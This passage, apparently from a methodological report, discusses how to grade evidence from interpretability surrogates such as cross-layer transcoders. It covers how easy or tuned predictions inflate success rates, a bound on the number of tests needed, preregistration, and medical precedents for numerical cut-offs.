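Researchers have so far published few numbers of this kind. Shi and colleagues found no standalone faithfulness audit of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to the audits of autoencoders. The nearest substitute is the correlation between graph influence and ablation effects, but it measures how well a graph ranks effects, not how often a stated prediction fails.

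### How the choice of predictions changes the rate

Researchers could get almost any success rate by choosing easier or harder predictions. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests a published account of how GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. When researchers changed the attention heads that write the name into the output, the model gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time. When they changed the heads that feed those heads, the rate was only 64.5%. Mixing the two tests equally would give 82%. These tests didn't use a surrogate, but predictions from a transcoder can also be easy or hard.

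Easy predictions are uninformative because they would come true under rival explanations as well. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, put this in mathematical terms. Let D be the information that one test gives, on average, for telling the network's real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no number of tests can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim, and confirms a false one with a probability of at most α, needs on average at least

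log(1/α) ÷ D

tests. For α = 5%, the top of this fraction is about 3. Tests that each give 0.1 units of information would have to number at least 30, and tests that give 0.001 units at least 3,000. A record of 20 successes out of 20 may therefore mean very little.

Tuning an intervention raises the success rate too. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests strengths from 1 to 30 for one circuit and from −30 to −1 for a competing one. It reports that strengthening the first and weakening the second corrected the model in every example where it had failed. This shows a suitable strength exists, but doesn't measure how often a prediction made in advance would succeed. Suppose a useless intervention had a 5% chance of producing the right answer at any one strength. With 30 independent tries, it would succeed at least once 79% of the time. Neighbouring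 strengths have similar effects, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The method of finding features also matters. When Jacopin searched by comparing decoder vectors, the results were features close to the final output, whereas tracing influence through a graph turned up planning features. The same interventions then led to different conclusions. Jacopin also had to guess the steering strengths used for the original finding about rhymes, because the paper doesn't report them. GRADE raters can take a level off for indirectness when trials describe a treatment too poorly to repeat, and taking one off seems fair here too.

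*DifFRACT* built about 150 graphs and, to avoid dropping failures, kept every one that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. Graphs that suggest a clear hypothesis may still be better than average. He et al. went further and registered their claims, with the expected number of tests, before intervening on seven language models. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits. Those claims concerned the models' own attention heads, so the figure isn't a success rate for surrogates, but people who test transcoders could copy the procedure. They would first write down their predictions, the intervention strengths and what counts as failure, and include predictions that would differ between two plausible mechanisms.

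Even a surrogate with a very low failure rate may be wrong about how many parts or steps a mechanism has. He et al. fitted surrogates to tiny networks that predicted the networks' responses to interventions almost perfectly. But in 1% of the fits, the surrogate was off by more than 20% on a measure of how strongly a network's parts depend on one another. That measure jumps at certain points, so a tiny error can put the surrogate on the wrong side of a jump. The size of the smallest circuit that can do a task jumps in a similar way, so a surrogate could get it wrong for the same reason.

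### Whether fixed cut-offs are defensible

A rater who knows the failure rate might want a rule, such as taking off no levels if at least 90% of predictions hold, one level if 70% to 90% hold, and two if fewer do. Medicine has one precedent for such a rule. *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, proposed accepting a surrogate outcome if treatment effects on it have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the effects on patients, rejecting it at 0.7 or below, and treating its validity as unclear in between. The report also acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted. According to Bujkiewicz and colleagues, IQWiG is still the only agency of its kind with a numerical minimum, while advisers to its British counterpart, NICE, suggest looking at the predicted effects on patients and their uncertainty instead.

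Strict cut-offs can reject good surrogates when data are scarce. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated a surrogate outcome whose true correlation was 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and fairly strong treatment effects, IQWiG's more lenient route to full proof succeeded only about 40% of the time. Both work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser rules, but the small-sample problem is real. In the invented example, even 20 successes out of 20 would have a lower limit of 84% and fail a 90% cut-off applied to that limit, and passing would take 35 out of 35. This objection to strict cut-offs is weaker in interpretability, though, because researchers can usually run more tests, without needing years for each trial.

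The choice of predictions is a bigger obstacle. With a 90% cut-off, the GPT-2 account would pass the easy test but lose two levels on the harder one. Cut-offs would make sense if everyone had to use the same fixed, public set of predictions, but nobody has built one for transcoders. Judging without cut-offs has a drawback too. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use verbal descriptions to grade companies' safety policies from A to F, and admit that graders may find the six levels hard to tell apart.

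IQWiG rates the reliability of the validation study before looking at the correlation, and if reliability is low, no correlation is high enough to support a conclusion. Raters of surrogates could borrow this step more easily than IQWiG's numbers, by first checking how researchers chose their predictions. If the researchers registered the predictions and included hard ones, 15 successes out of 20 would be a reason to take off one or two levels, depending on how serious a mistake would be. If they tuned each intervention until it worked, the rater should ignore the 75% success rate and keep the full deduction.
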